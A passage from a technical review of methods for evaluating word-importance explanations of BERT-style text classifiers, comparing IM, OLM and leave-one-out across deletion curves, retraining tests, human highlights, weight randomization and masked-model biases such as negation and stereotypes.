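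| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out by deletion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

LIME does much better than leave-one-out, although both remove words the same way the test does. LIME deletes on average half the words from each of many copies of the text, then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Its scores therefore reflect texts like those in the middle of the curve, while leave-one-out uses only texts with one missing word. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting any one of the three adjectives leaves two others, so leave-one-out may give all three low scores.

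The explainer in the first row searches for the ranking with the best difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It adds one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts these measures as a definition of quality should use any other explainer. They found no strong evidence that the search exploits quirks of the classifier, and it also did well on other tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) later applied the same idea to image classifiers, training a network to produce rankings that maximize the area under the insertion curve. The paper presents its case as conditional on accepting such curves as a measure of faithfulness.

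Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of text classifiers without changing the predictions or explanations for ordinary test inputs. Their method works because the highlighted words alone, the remaining words alone and complete texts tend to be different kinds of input, which a classifier can treat differently. Two classifiers can therefore behave identically on complete texts but have very different scores, because the measures depend on outputs for incomplete texts. This is a more direct problem for comparisons between classifiers than for comparisons between explainers for one classifier.

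### Later work on the choice of filler

Image researchers have studied the bias in more detail than text researchers. Image tests also have to replace what they remove, for example with black, noise, or a patch from a generative model. The generated patch is the closest counterpart to BERT's predictions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, add that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal information, apart from the pixels inside it.

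Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that the filler can determine the winner even for a linear model, whose output is a constant plus the sum of each input times its weight. Setting an input to zero changes the output by weight × value, so the best ranking uses that product. Adding random noise to an input changes the output by weight × noise, so the best ranking depends only on the weights. Suppose one input has weight 1 and value 5, and another has weight 3 and value 1:

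| Filler | Change from the first input | Change from the second input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 3 |
| Added noise, averaging 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Changing the filler reverses the ranking of the explainers, even though the model and the inputs stay the same. A different family of explainers scores best with each filler, and occlusion is among the best when the filler is zero.

Picard and colleagues tested 11 fillers and found that the ranking of explainers under deletion changed greatly with the filler. The ranking under insertion was more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution for the classifier. Deletion gained most of its score early, while the images were still close to normal. If text behaves similarly, this supports Kim and colleagues' decision to stop their curve at 20%.

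Picard and colleagues reject generative fillers for these tests. In their example, a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A correct explanation highlights the snow, but when the test removes it, a generative model fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the picture is snowy. The classifier's output doesn't fall, so the explanation scores badly. "Hot" in "hot air balloons" fails the BERT-filled test for the same reason. Picard and colleagues recommend a filler that does not depend on the image and leaves the classifier with as little information as possible. No filler they tried fully removed the information while keeping the image in-distribution.

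Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared three explainers, including integrated gradients. When the test removed the most important regions first, integrated gradients ranked first if the regions were filled with patches from random training images, and last if they were filled by a generative model. These positions reversed when the test removed the least important regions first. Blücher and colleagues therefore combined the two orders by measuring the area between their curves, which gave consistent rankings across 40 removal methods. Picard and colleagues tried this measure with more explainers and fillers and found that it did not fully remove the inconsistency. Pham and colleagues' table contains only curves that start with the most important words, so it doesn't show how IM would do on the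 combined measure.

Some changes to the tests address unnatural inputs but not the shared removal method. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) measures an image classifier's shift towards one plausible class, because unnatural inputs can push a prediction towards almost any class. This would make little difference on SST-2, which has only two labels.

*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) and *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) both report "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023. Rather than removing whole tokens, these tests set random entries of each token's vector to zero, with a probability that depends on the token's score. For comprehensiveness, a token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its entries, and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. This makes the change more gradual,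 but zeroing entries is another removal method and may favour explainers that also set vectors to zero. The size of the scores also matters, not just their order, so how IM's bits are converted to a scale from 0 to 1 would affect the result.

The same bias has come up again for large language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that an explainer called Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing parts of the input. Zhou and Shah's results suggest that this claim is too strong for a whole curve, because leave-one-out lost to LIME there despite using the test's own removal method. The 2026 paper removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class changes, instead of how far its probability falls,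 and suggests that this may weaken Value Zeroing's advantage.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also counts changed predictions in its versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but leave-one-out keeps its advantage at the first step. With two labels, the prediction changes when the probability of the original label falls below 0.5. If deleting any single word can cause this, deleting the word that leave-one-out ranks first will too.

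## Tests by retraining, human highlights and randomized classifiers

Deletion curves favour explainers that remove words the same way the curves do, so Pham and colleagues also compared IM with leave-one-out by deletion on three other tests. They retrained the classifier on texts without the highest-scoring words, compared the scores with words that human annotators had highlighted, and measured how much the scores changed when they randomized part of the classifier. Both methods used differences in log-odds, so the scale alone can't explain the results.

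### Retraining without the top-scored words

Remove and Retrain, or ROAR, deals with unnatural text by changing the classifier instead of the filler. Hooker and colleagues introduced it for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Applied to text, it has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and score every word in the training and validation texts.
2. Remove a fixed percentage of the words from each text, starting with the highest scores.
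3. Train a new classifier on the shortened training texts.
4. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the shortened validation texts.

The new classifier learns from texts with missing words, so such texts are not out-of-distribution for it. Low accuracy is a good result for the explainer, because it means the removed words held information about the label that the remaining words lack.

Pham and colleagues ran this test on SST-2, training five new classifiers for each condition. They removed at most 30% of the words because annotators had marked only 37% of the tokens as important, and some SST-2 texts have as few as four tokens. A second version of the test replaces each removed word with BERT's most probable token. The table shows the mean accuracy in percent, where lower is better. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large between IM and deletion if the two were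 equally good.

| Words removed | Filler in the test | IM | Deletion | Random words | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 76.22 | 74.59 | 89.22 | 0.037 |
| 20% | None | 70.07 | 68.94 | 87.75 | 0.174 |
| 30% | None | 66.54 | 67.89 | 85.62 | 0.197 |
| 10% | BERT | 77.36 | 76.79 | 89.38 | 0.267 |
| 20% | BERT | 71.56 | 71.95 | 88.23 | 0.631 |
| 30% | BERT | 67.68 | 67.62 | 85.21 | 0.925 |

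Accuracy on the complete texts was 92.62%. Removing the words that either method ranked highest left accuracy 12 to 19 points lower than removing random words did, so both methods find words that carry sentiment. The two methods never differed by more than 1.63 points.

Deletion has the lower accuracy in four of the six comparisons and IM in two, but only one difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be about 26%. Multiplying the smallest p-value by six, a standard correction for multiple comparisons, gives 0.22. The data show no advantage for IM and only weak evidence of one for deletion.

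These results don't show that the methods are equal either. With 30% of the words deleted, the accuracy of the five classifiers in the IM condition had a standard deviation of 1.89 points, which is larger than the 1.35-point difference between the two methods. The five classifiers learned from the same shortened texts, so their spread reflects only the randomness of retraining. Explaining a different original classifier could also change the result.

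The only significant difference is in the version that deletes words, which is also how the leave-one-out explainer removes them. Retraining removes that explainer's guaranteed lead at the first step, but the explainer may still have a small advantage because it shares a removal method with the test. The pattern could equally be due to chance.

Pham and colleagues state that at most 1% of the texts stayed unchanged after BERT filled the gaps. This is puzzling because BERT's first choice on SST is often the original word. Removing 10% of a ten-token text leaves a single gap, so one would expect BERT to restore many short texts completely unless the top-scored words are unusually hard to predict.

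### What the new classifier can learn

ROAR tests a different classifier from the one that the scores explain. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the original classifier relied on "great". A correct explanation ranks "great" first and the test removes it, but the new classifier can learn to use "liked" instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct explanation gets a poor result. If accuracy falls no further than when random words are removed, the explanation may be wrong or the texts may contain redundant words.

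ROAR therefore measures the information that the removed words add to the rest of the text, which is close to what Harbecke wants OLM to measure. If anything, this should help IM, which tends to give low scores to words that the context predicts, so IM's failure to take a clear lead is more informative than its last place on the deletion curves.

Madsen and colleagues propose a recursive version of ROAR. After each round of removal, they train a new classifier and recalculate the scores, so "liked" can get the highest score once "great" is gone. On an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, four of which carry the same information about the label, only the recursive version matched the known correct result. On long health records, a gradient-based explainer did better than random only under the recursive version. Pham and colleagues used ordinary ROAR. Redundancy may therefore hide a difference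 between their two methods, but it doesn't make the whole test inconclusive, since both methods clearly beat random removal.

Removing words can also reveal the correct label. Suppose an explainer gives "bad" a high score in negative reviews but not in positive ones such as "not bad at all". The test deletes "bad" only from the negative reviews, so the new classifier can learn that "bad" signals praise. This raises its accuracy and makes the explainer look worse than it is. Both IM and leave-one-out can leak the label this way, because they give positive scores only to words that support the label in question. In the SST-2 results, accuracy fell with every further removal, so the leak did not outweigh the loss of information, but it may have affected the two methods differently.

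An explanation can score well on ROAR without being faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows this with an example of two coin flips, where the label is the result of the first. Some explanations mark the first coin as important and others the second, depending on the model. When an explanation marks the second coin, ROAR removes it and the label remains easy to predict. An explainer that always marks the first coin, without using any model, gets a better score because ROAR then removes all information about the label every time.

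Song and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the classifier, because the blur uses only the map, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The pixels chosen from a blurred map form connected patches, and removing these tends to take away more of an object than removing scattered pixels. They did not test text, where neighbouring words are less alike than neighbouring pixels, but their coin example applies to any kind of data. A fixed list of strong sentiment words, compiled without a classifier, might do well on SST-2 under ROAR.

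### Comparing the scores with human highlights

The annotators of SST, e-SNLI and MultiRC marked words or sentences that support the correct label. Pham and colleagues measured how well the words that each method scores highly overlap with these highlights. They used three measures:

- Precision is the share of the method's words that the annotators also highlighted.
- Recall is the share of the annotators' words that the method found.
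- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.

For the negative review "For starters, the story is just too slim.", leave-one-out by deletion had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75. This is consistent with annotators highlighting four tokens and the method picking three of them and no others. IM had a precision and a recall of 0.5, as it would if it picked four tokens and annotators had highlighted two of them.

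For SST, Pham and colleagues treated a phrase as highlighted only if its rating was clearly positive or negative and it was no longer than half the sentence. For e-SNLI, they made one set of the words highlighted by at least two annotators and a stricter set of the words highlighted by all three. For MultiRC, every token in a marked sentence counts as highlighted.

| | SST | e-SNLI, two or more annotators | e-SNLI, three annotators | MultiRC |
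|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, IM | 0.5186 | 0.5239 | 0.4570 | 0.0931 |
| F1, deletion | 0.5338 | 0.5437 | 0.5214 | 0.2317 |
| Precision, IM | 0.5129 | 0.4599 | 0.3814 | 0.1784 |
| Precision, deletion | 0.4760 | 0.4867 | 0.4687 | 0.1940 |
| Recall, IM | 0.5245 | 0.6085 | 0.5699 | 0.0630 |
| Recall, deletion | 0.6077 | 0.6158 | 0.5875 | 0.2876 |

Deletion has the higher F1 in every column. IM leads only in precision on SST, where it finds fewer of the highlighted words but also selects fewer unhighlighted ones.

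These results depend on where one draws the line between highlighted and other words. Pham and colleagues set negative scores to zero and tried 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, then reported each method at its best threshold. A method's coverage is the share of tokens that remain highlighted. The last row of this table gives the F1 that one would get by highlighting every token, calculated from the annotators' coverage:

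| | SST | e-SNLI, two or more annotators | e-SNLI, three annotators | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, IM | 30% | 21% | 14% | 6% |
| Coverage, deletion | 40% | 19% | 10% | 27% |
| Coverage, annotators | 37% | 18% | 9% | 16% |
| F1 of highlighting everything | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

On SST and MultiRC, highlighting every token would give a higher F1 than either method, so F1 on these datasets is a poor measure of how well the two methods select words.

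The large F1 gap on MultiRC is weak evidence that deletion picks better words than IM, because deletion gets its higher F1 mostly by highlighting more of them. Deletion highlights 27% of the tokens and finds 29% of the words the annotators highlighted, while IM highlights 6% and finds 6%. Choosing the same numbers of tokens at random would give about the same recall and a precision of about 0.16, not much lower than either method's.

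The choice of thresholds probably contributed to the gap. Both methods did best on SST and MultiRC at 0.05, the lowest threshold Pham and colleagues tried, so a lower one might have done better. On MultiRC, the average size of an IM score was less than half that threshold, while the average for deletion was above it. A finer range of thresholds could have raised IM's coverage and reduced the gap.

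Pham and colleagues attribute IM's low recall to the low scores it gives predictable words, which fall below the threshold for highlighting. This explanation fits SST and MultiRC, where IM highlights fewer words than deletion, but not e-SNLI, where IM highlights more words and still finds slightly fewer of the annotators' words. The e-SNLI results are the best evidence for deletion, because both methods do far better there than highlighting everything, and deletion does not win by highlighting more words. Its lead is largest for the words on which all three annotators agreed.

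Even a clear lead in agreement with human highlights would show that a method's explanations are more plausible, not that they are more faithful, because a classifier can reach the correct label in a different way from people. Madsen and colleagues masked every token of one sentence in each SNLI pair, in both training and testing. RoBERTa still labelled 71% of the pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. A classifier can therefore find enough clues in one sentence of most pairs, even though the task is to compare two. A faithful explanation of such a classifier would highlight those clues and agree poorly with annotators who had compared the two sentences.

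The classifier was also wrong in almost a third of cases on MultiRC, and there is little reason to expect that in those cases it relied on the sentences that support the right answer.

### Randomizing the last layer

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, tests explanations by randomizing a network's weights, which requires neither removal nor annotators. The weights encode what the network has learned, so an explanation that is useful for finding faults in the model should change when they change. For the simple model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient-based explanation consists of the weights w₁ and w₂, so any change in the weights changes the explanation. In a deep network, Adebayo and colleagues replace the learned weights with random ones, in a single layer or in all of them, and compare the explanations before and after.

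This test bears directly on how much of an IM score comes from each model, because randomizing the classifier leaves the masked language model untouched. Pham and colleagues randomized only the last layer, the one that converts BERT's summary of a text into probabilities for the labels. They did this with three SST-2 and three e-SNLI classifiers:

| | SST-2, IM | SST-2, deletion | e-SNLI, IM | e-SNLI, deletion |
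|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that change sign | 62.27% | 71.41% | 49.57% | 56.07% |
| Average change in a score | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that IM is insensitive to the classifier. They attribute this to the scores of predictable words, such as "hot" in the balloon text, which stay near zero.

The log-odds limit on IM scores explains how this can happen. A newly randomized layer typically has small weights and gives the labels nearly equal probabilities. At an output of 0.5, a word to which the masked model gives a probability of 0.98 must score between −0.06 and 0.06 bits, a limit that does not apply to leave-one-out by deletion. Such a word therefore scores near zero after randomization, whatever the new weights are. If it also scored near zero before, the test shows no change, even though the original classifier may have relied on it heavily.

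The percentages of changed signs are weaker evidence than they look. In a last layer with two labels, reversing the sign of every weight swaps the two probabilities, which reverses the sign of every score under both methods. Random initialization normally makes any set of weights as likely as the same weights with opposite signs. If the explained label stays the same, a nonzero score should therefore change sign in half of all randomizations under either method. Both 71% and 62% are far from this long-run average, and probably depend on which random weights the three SST-2 classifiers received. A higher percentage is not in itself better, because an explainer that did not use the classifier and drew new random scores each time would also change half of the signs and so appear sensitive to it.

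The average change in a score doesn't have this flaw, but it depends on how large the scores are. On SST, IM scores were smaller than deletion scores on average, which accounts for part of the difference between 0.31 and 0.46. On e-SNLI the two averages were equal, so score size doesn't explain the smaller change in IM scores. Low limits for predictable words may explain it, but Pham and colleagues did not report the changes separately for predictable and unpredictable words.

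The results indicate only that IM scores change less than deletion scores when the classifier's last layer is replaced. Half or more of the IM scores still changed sign, so the results don't show that IM ignores the classifier. An unchanged score is also not necessarily an error, because the layers below the last one keep their trained weights. A classifier with a random last layer may still respond more strongly to "great" than to "the", and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

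Later work also found that the results of such tests depend on how one runs them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that results vary with the data. Two gradient-based methods both passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that how one randomizes the weights may matter too. It compares explanations by rank correlation, which checks whether the same inputs stay at the top. Computing rank correlation on the absolute size of IM scores would give a more direct answer than counting signs. If the same words kept the highest and lowest scores under a random last layer, the masked language model or the lower layers would have to be responsible.

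### Other classifiers and datasets

No later study appears to have repeated these three tests for IM with newer classifiers or masked language models. The closest work, by Madsen and colleagues on masked fine-tuning, tests leave-one-out with [MASK], not IM. It adapts recursive ROAR to a classifier that can already process masked text, so the test needs no retraining and runs on the same classifier that the scores explain.

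Its results vary widely with the dataset. Leave-one-out did much better than integrated gradients on SST-2, but the two were nearly equal, at 40.2 and 40.3, on bAbI-2, a set of artificial stories with questions. Leave-one-out's score on SST-2 also fell from 51.6 to 16.6 when the test ignored the sign of the word scores and ranked words by absolute size, because the test then masked words that counted against the label along with those that supported it.

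The type of classifier can matter as much as the dataset. In Madsen and colleagues' earlier experiments with recursive ROAR, integrated gradients scored 56.7 on SNLI with RoBERTa. With an older type of network, it scored −13.9, which is worse than removing random words. Pham and colleagues ran ROAR with one type of classifier on one dataset, so even a clear difference between IM and deletion there might not carry over to other classifiers or datasets.

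## What changes when the replacement model changes

IM and OLM scores depend on both the classifier and the masked language model. Most tests so far changed the classifier or the way of removing words, but used BERT for the replacements. One can instead keep the classifier and change the source of the replacements. If a word's score then changes, the replacements must be the cause, because the classifier still gives the same output for the same text.

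### One classifier, four sets of replacements

Kim and colleagues ran this experiment in 2020 with a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. They computed IM scores for the same reviews with four distributions over BERT's vocabulary:

- Uniform: every token has a probability of 1/30,522.
- Word frequency: each token's probability is its share of the training data, whatever the context.
- Pretrained BERT: the masked model from their other experiments.
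- Fine-tuned BERT: the same masked model after two further passes through SST-2, during which it practised predicting hidden words in film reviews.

They found the explanations based on the uniform distribution inaccurate. Those based on word frequency, a shortcut Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used in 2008, looked slightly clearer but still misleading. With pretrained BERT, the important words stood out, but "film" and "movie" also got high scores, although neither word should reveal much about a reviewer's opinion.

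Fine-tuning the masked model lowered the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, even though the classifier was the same. If these scores are in bits, as the IM formula implies, hiding "movie" reduced the odds of the label by 35% with pretrained BERT and by 20% with fine-tuned BERT.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of masked model can change an attribution a great deal, but weak evidence that the fine-tuned model's scores are more accurate. Kim and colleagues show only a few example sentences and judge their plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted words look reasonable. They report no deletion curves for the four distributions. A classifier could also have learned to respond to "film", for example because the word is more common in favourable reviews, and a score of 0.007 would then be too low.

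### Why "film" can outrank the sentiment words

Harbecke's draws for "good film, but very glum" show how a general-purpose masked model can make such a word look important. Nothing in this short text except "film" itself indicates that it is a film review, so once the word is hidden, BERT proposes nouns from all kinds of text. In 100 draws, it returned "film" at most once. These are some of the replacements that came up more often, with the classifier's probability for "positive", which was 0.98 for the original review:

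| Replacement for "film" | Draws | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| looking | 11 | 0.96 |
| news | 5 | 0.018 |
| idea | 4 | 0.001 |
| taste | 4 | 0.94 |
| morning | 3 | 0.006 |
| job | 3 | 0.99 |
| question | 2 | 0.001 |

Harbecke lists 18 replacements that were drawn at least twice, for a total of 55 draws. The average probability of "positive" over those 55 is 0.41, so "film" scores about 0.57. By the same calculation, "glum" scores about 0.5 and "good" only 0.24. The largest score he reports for any word in this review is also 0.57, so "film" probably ranked first.

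He concludes that the strength of "good" depends on the noun that follows it. That may be true of this classifier, but "good morning, but very glum" is also very unlike anything in a collection of film reviews, so training did little to determine the classifier's output for it. We can't tell from the sampled replacements which explanation is right.

Training the masked model on reviews can lower the score of "film" in two ways. The model may predict "film" itself more often, which limits the word's score because OLM's scale limits the score of any predictable word. The model's other predictions may shift from "news" and "idea" to "movie" and "comedy", which leave the review's opinion unchanged. Kim and colleagues do not report how much each change contributed to their result.

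Harbecke suggests a different remedy for future work. He would train a second network to recognize whether a text belongs to the dataset, and combine its output with the masked language model's probabilities when choosing replacements. A text like "Good morning, but very glum", which is unlikely to be a film review, would then get little weight in an explanation of a film review classifier.

Adapting the masked model to the task may also lower the scores of sentiment words, along with that of "film". Most reviews express the same opinion throughout, so a model trained on reviews can learn to infer from the rest of the text whether a hidden adjective is favourable. Its replacements would then agree with the original adjective more often, which would reduce the adjective's score. The published scores for "film" and "movie" do not show whether this happened.

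### The opinion that BERT expects

The score of a sentiment word depends on which opinions the masked language model's predictions express. Of the seven methods Harbecke and Alt compared on the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only OLM and its companion measure OLM-S gave "forced" a high score. Deleting "forced" leaves the review clearly negative, but replacing it with words such as "warm" and "wonderful" turns the review positive.

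Of the 43 draws that Harbecke and Alt list for "forced", 19 changed the label to "positive". The score based on these draws is about 0.45, but the score for all 100 could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.77, depending on the other 57. A person who had read "thoroughly condescending" at the end of the review would probably not guess "wonderful" for the first word, so the high score partly reflects how little BERT's guesses depended on those later words.

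To see how much this matters, suppose two masked models choose from the same six replacements. The classifier's outputs in this table are real, but the probabilities from the masked models are invented:

| Replacement for "forced" | Classifier's probability of "negative" | Masked model A | Masked model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| cold | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| old | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
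| warm | 0.0007 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| beautiful | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| wonderful | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| **Average output** | | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| **OLM score of "forced"** | | 0.70 | 0.10 |

"Forced" looks like one of the main reasons for the label with model A, but a minor one with model B. Both scores are correct by OLM's definition, but they are based on different assumptions about what the critic might have written.

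In general, the output for the original text cancels out when we compare the OLM scores from two masked models:

score with A − score with B = Σ (p_B(w) − p_A(w)) · f(x₋ᵢ, w).

The difference in scores therefore depends on how much the masked models' predictions for the gap differ, and on how much the classifier's output varies between the words whose probabilities differ. If the classifier gives the same output for every candidate, any two masked models give the same score. The difference also can't exceed the probability we would have to move between words to turn one model's list into the other's. In the table, we would have to move 0.60, and the scores differ by the full 0.60 because the classifier's outputs are all close to 0 or 1.

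This limit does not apply to IM. If the classifier gave the original review a probability of 0.999, the IM score of "forced" would be 11.2 bits with model A and 6.8 bits with model B. Both scores are high, but the rank of "forced" among the other words could change.

Published comparisons of real masked models are limited. When Pham and colleagues repeated their deletion test with RoBERTa instead of BERT, IM kept its rank among the explainers, but the results are averages over a dataset, so they cannot show whether the scores of individual words stayed the same. Harbecke writes that the effect of different language models should be investigated, but that doing so would take vast resources. To explain a single text, he recommends several well-suited language models rather than one, though he does not test this.

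### Agreement with other methods

OLM agrees even less with integrated gradients than with deletion or [UNK], as the average correlations from Harbecke and Alt show. The two rows without OLM come from Harbecke's thesis:

| | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLM and deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| OLM and [UNK] | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| OLM and integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
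| Deletion and [UNK] | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Deletion and integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The low correlations show that OLM differs from other methods, but not that it is better, although Harbecke and Alt present them as a sign that OLM adds something the others lack. Adding enough random noise to the deletion scores would also lower their correlation with the original scores to 0.60, without improving them. The low correlations with integrated gradients also don't show which of the two methods is wrong, because correlation is symmetric.

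All the correlations are lowest on CoLA, where the classifier judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. This is a hard case for fluent replacements. BERT learned mostly from acceptable sentences, so it tends to repair unacceptable ones. In "The person confessed responsible", it replaces "confessed" with "was", and the classifier's probability for "unacceptable" falls from nearly 1 to 0.0004. In an acceptable sentence, most of BERT's replacements are acceptable too, so the classifier's output barely changes, and the highest score of any word in "This teacher is a genius" is 0.056.

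Harbecke measured this difference on 165 unacceptable and 678 acceptable sentences that the classifier labelled correctly and confidently. With OLM, the highest word score in a sentence averaged 0.893 for the unacceptable sentences and 0.172 for the acceptable ones. Deletion and [UNK] gave higher scores in the acceptable sentences, probably because removing a word often makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable. The choice of method therefore affects whether the classifier seems to rely on particular words mainly when it rejects a sentence or mainly when it accepts one.

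OLM shows which single-word changes would repair a sentence, and deletion shows which omissions would ruin it. Both are real properties of the classifier, but neither fully explains how it judges grammar. BERT also can't explain the whole drop in correlation on CoLA, because the correlation between deletion and [UNK] falls by about half too, from 0.73 on MNLI to 0.35 on CoLA, and neither method uses BERT.

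Harbecke also tried OLM on a dataset called FAVA, in which an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence differ in how they use a verb. "Michael poured the soup into the bucket" is acceptable, but "Michael poured the bucket with the soup" is not. He expected verbs to matter most, and they did score higher than the average word, at 0.400 against 0.115 in unacceptable sentences and 0.096 against 0.043 in acceptable ones. But the average includes articles and full stops, which BERT usually predicts easily, so verbs might score above it even if the classifier gave them no special weight.

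### Negation and repeated words

Other researchers have measured tendencies in masked models' predictions that would affect these averages. Their studies do not compute attributions, so the consequences for IM and OLM described below are inferences from the formula.

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested negation with 72 simple sentences from an older psychological experiment, half of them affirmative ("A robin is a bird", "A robin is a tree") and half negative ("A robin is not a bird", "A robin is not a tree"). She hid the last word and checked whether BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. Both sizes of BERT did so for every affirmative sentence and for none of the negative ones, as if "not" were absent.

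BERT did much better on a set of more natural statements, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The smaller version gave the true ending a higher probability in 87.5% of the negative cases, and the larger version did so in all of them. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more common in the training data. The set has only 16 items, but they are closer to the language of film reviews than the sentences about robins are, so the result of 0% probably overstates the problem for sentiment classifiers.

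Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted a negation such as "not" into 42,867 factual statements with a missing word and compared BERT's predictions with and without it. In the two largest groups of statements, the smaller BERT's top prediction stayed the same 52% and 59% of the time. The larger BERT predicted "fly" for both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot".

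A BERT model trained from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative statements completed only about 20% of new statements correctly. After it was fine-tuned to classify statements as true or false, it was right every time. IM and OLM may therefore explain a classifier that has learned what "not" means using replacements from a masked model that hasn't learned it.

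Changing the replacement model could change a word's score considerably, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier gives "the jokes are not funny" a probability of 0.95 for "negative". The probability stays at 0.95 if "funny" is replaced with another favourable word, such as "clever", but falls to 0.20 with an unfavourable one, such as "bad". If critics use a favourable word after "not" 90% of the time, the correct average probability is 0.875, and "funny" scores 0.95 − 0.875 = 0.075. A masked model that doesn't account for "not" might give favourable words a total probability of only 60%. The average would then be 0.65, and "funny" would score 0.30, four times as much.

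BERT also tends to repeat words from the surrounding text. Whenever its top prediction for one of Ettinger's affirmative sentences was not the right category, it repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Kassner and Schütze provoked similar errors by putting a misleading word before a statement. When they put "Talk?" before "Birds can", the top prediction changed from "fly" to "talk". The larger BERT had completed 146 common-sense statements correctly, but it got only 17% of them right when a plausible wrong answer came first.

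The same tendency may have lowered OLM's score for "forced", because BERT's most probable replacement, "familiar", is already the next word in the review and leaves the label negative.

### Stereotypes

Masked models also reproduce stereotypes. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) collected about 8,500 sentences with a gap and three possible words for it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the choices are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (unrelated). A model without a preference would give the stereotypical word a higher probability than its opposite in 50% of cases. The smaller BERT did so in 57.5% and the smaller RoBERTa in 53.6%. BERT also gave the unrelated word a higher probability than a meaningful one in 17.5% of comparisons, and RoBERTa did in 28.1%, so their likely replacements were not always sensible.

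In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) used 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as a "female astrophysicist" and a "male astrophysicist". They hid each shared word in turn and added up the logarithms of the model's probabilities for those words. The more stereotypical sentence got the higher total in 60.5% of the pairs with BERT, 64.1% with RoBERTa and 67.0% with ALBERT, another successor to BERT.

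Nangia and colleagues criticize StereoSet's approach because a word can get a higher probability just by being more common. They also report that annotators confirmed only 62% of its examples, compared with 80% of those in their own dataset, CrowS-Pairs. The first criticism matters less for IM and OLM, which weight replacements by their probability whether it comes from a stereotype or from word frequency. Both datasets reflect American stereotypes. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also notes that CrowS-Pairs consists of short, isolated sentences, which limits what it can show about longer texts.

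A stereotype in the masked model could keep attributions from showing the same stereotype in the classifier. In an invented example, a classifier's output falls by 0.5 whenever another word replaces "she". If the masked model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 in a sentence about a nurse and 0.3 in a sentence about a surgeon, the OLM score of "she" is 0.05 for the nurse and 0.35 for the surgeon. An auditor would conclude that the classifier uses gender mainly in texts about surgeons, although it responds to "she" in the same way in both. We cannot tell how large this effect is in practice from the measured preferences of 54% to 67%, because they only count how often one option beats another and do not show how far the probabilities differ.

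Kim and colleagues expect explanations to become more plausible as language models get better at predicting words. Better prediction would help with "film", but it may not help with stereotypes, because a perfect model of what people write would reproduce their stereotypes too. Nadeem and colleagues found that models that were better at telling meaningful words from unrelated ones also had stronger stereotypical preferences, which they think may be unavoidable as long as the training text contains stereotypes.

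### Probabilities that do not fit together

A further problem appears when we compare the scores of several words in one text. Each score uses a separate list of probabilities, and the lists need not fit together. Take two neighbouring gaps that could contain "great fun", "great mess", "total fun" or "total mess". In any real collection of texts, the following two ratios are equal:

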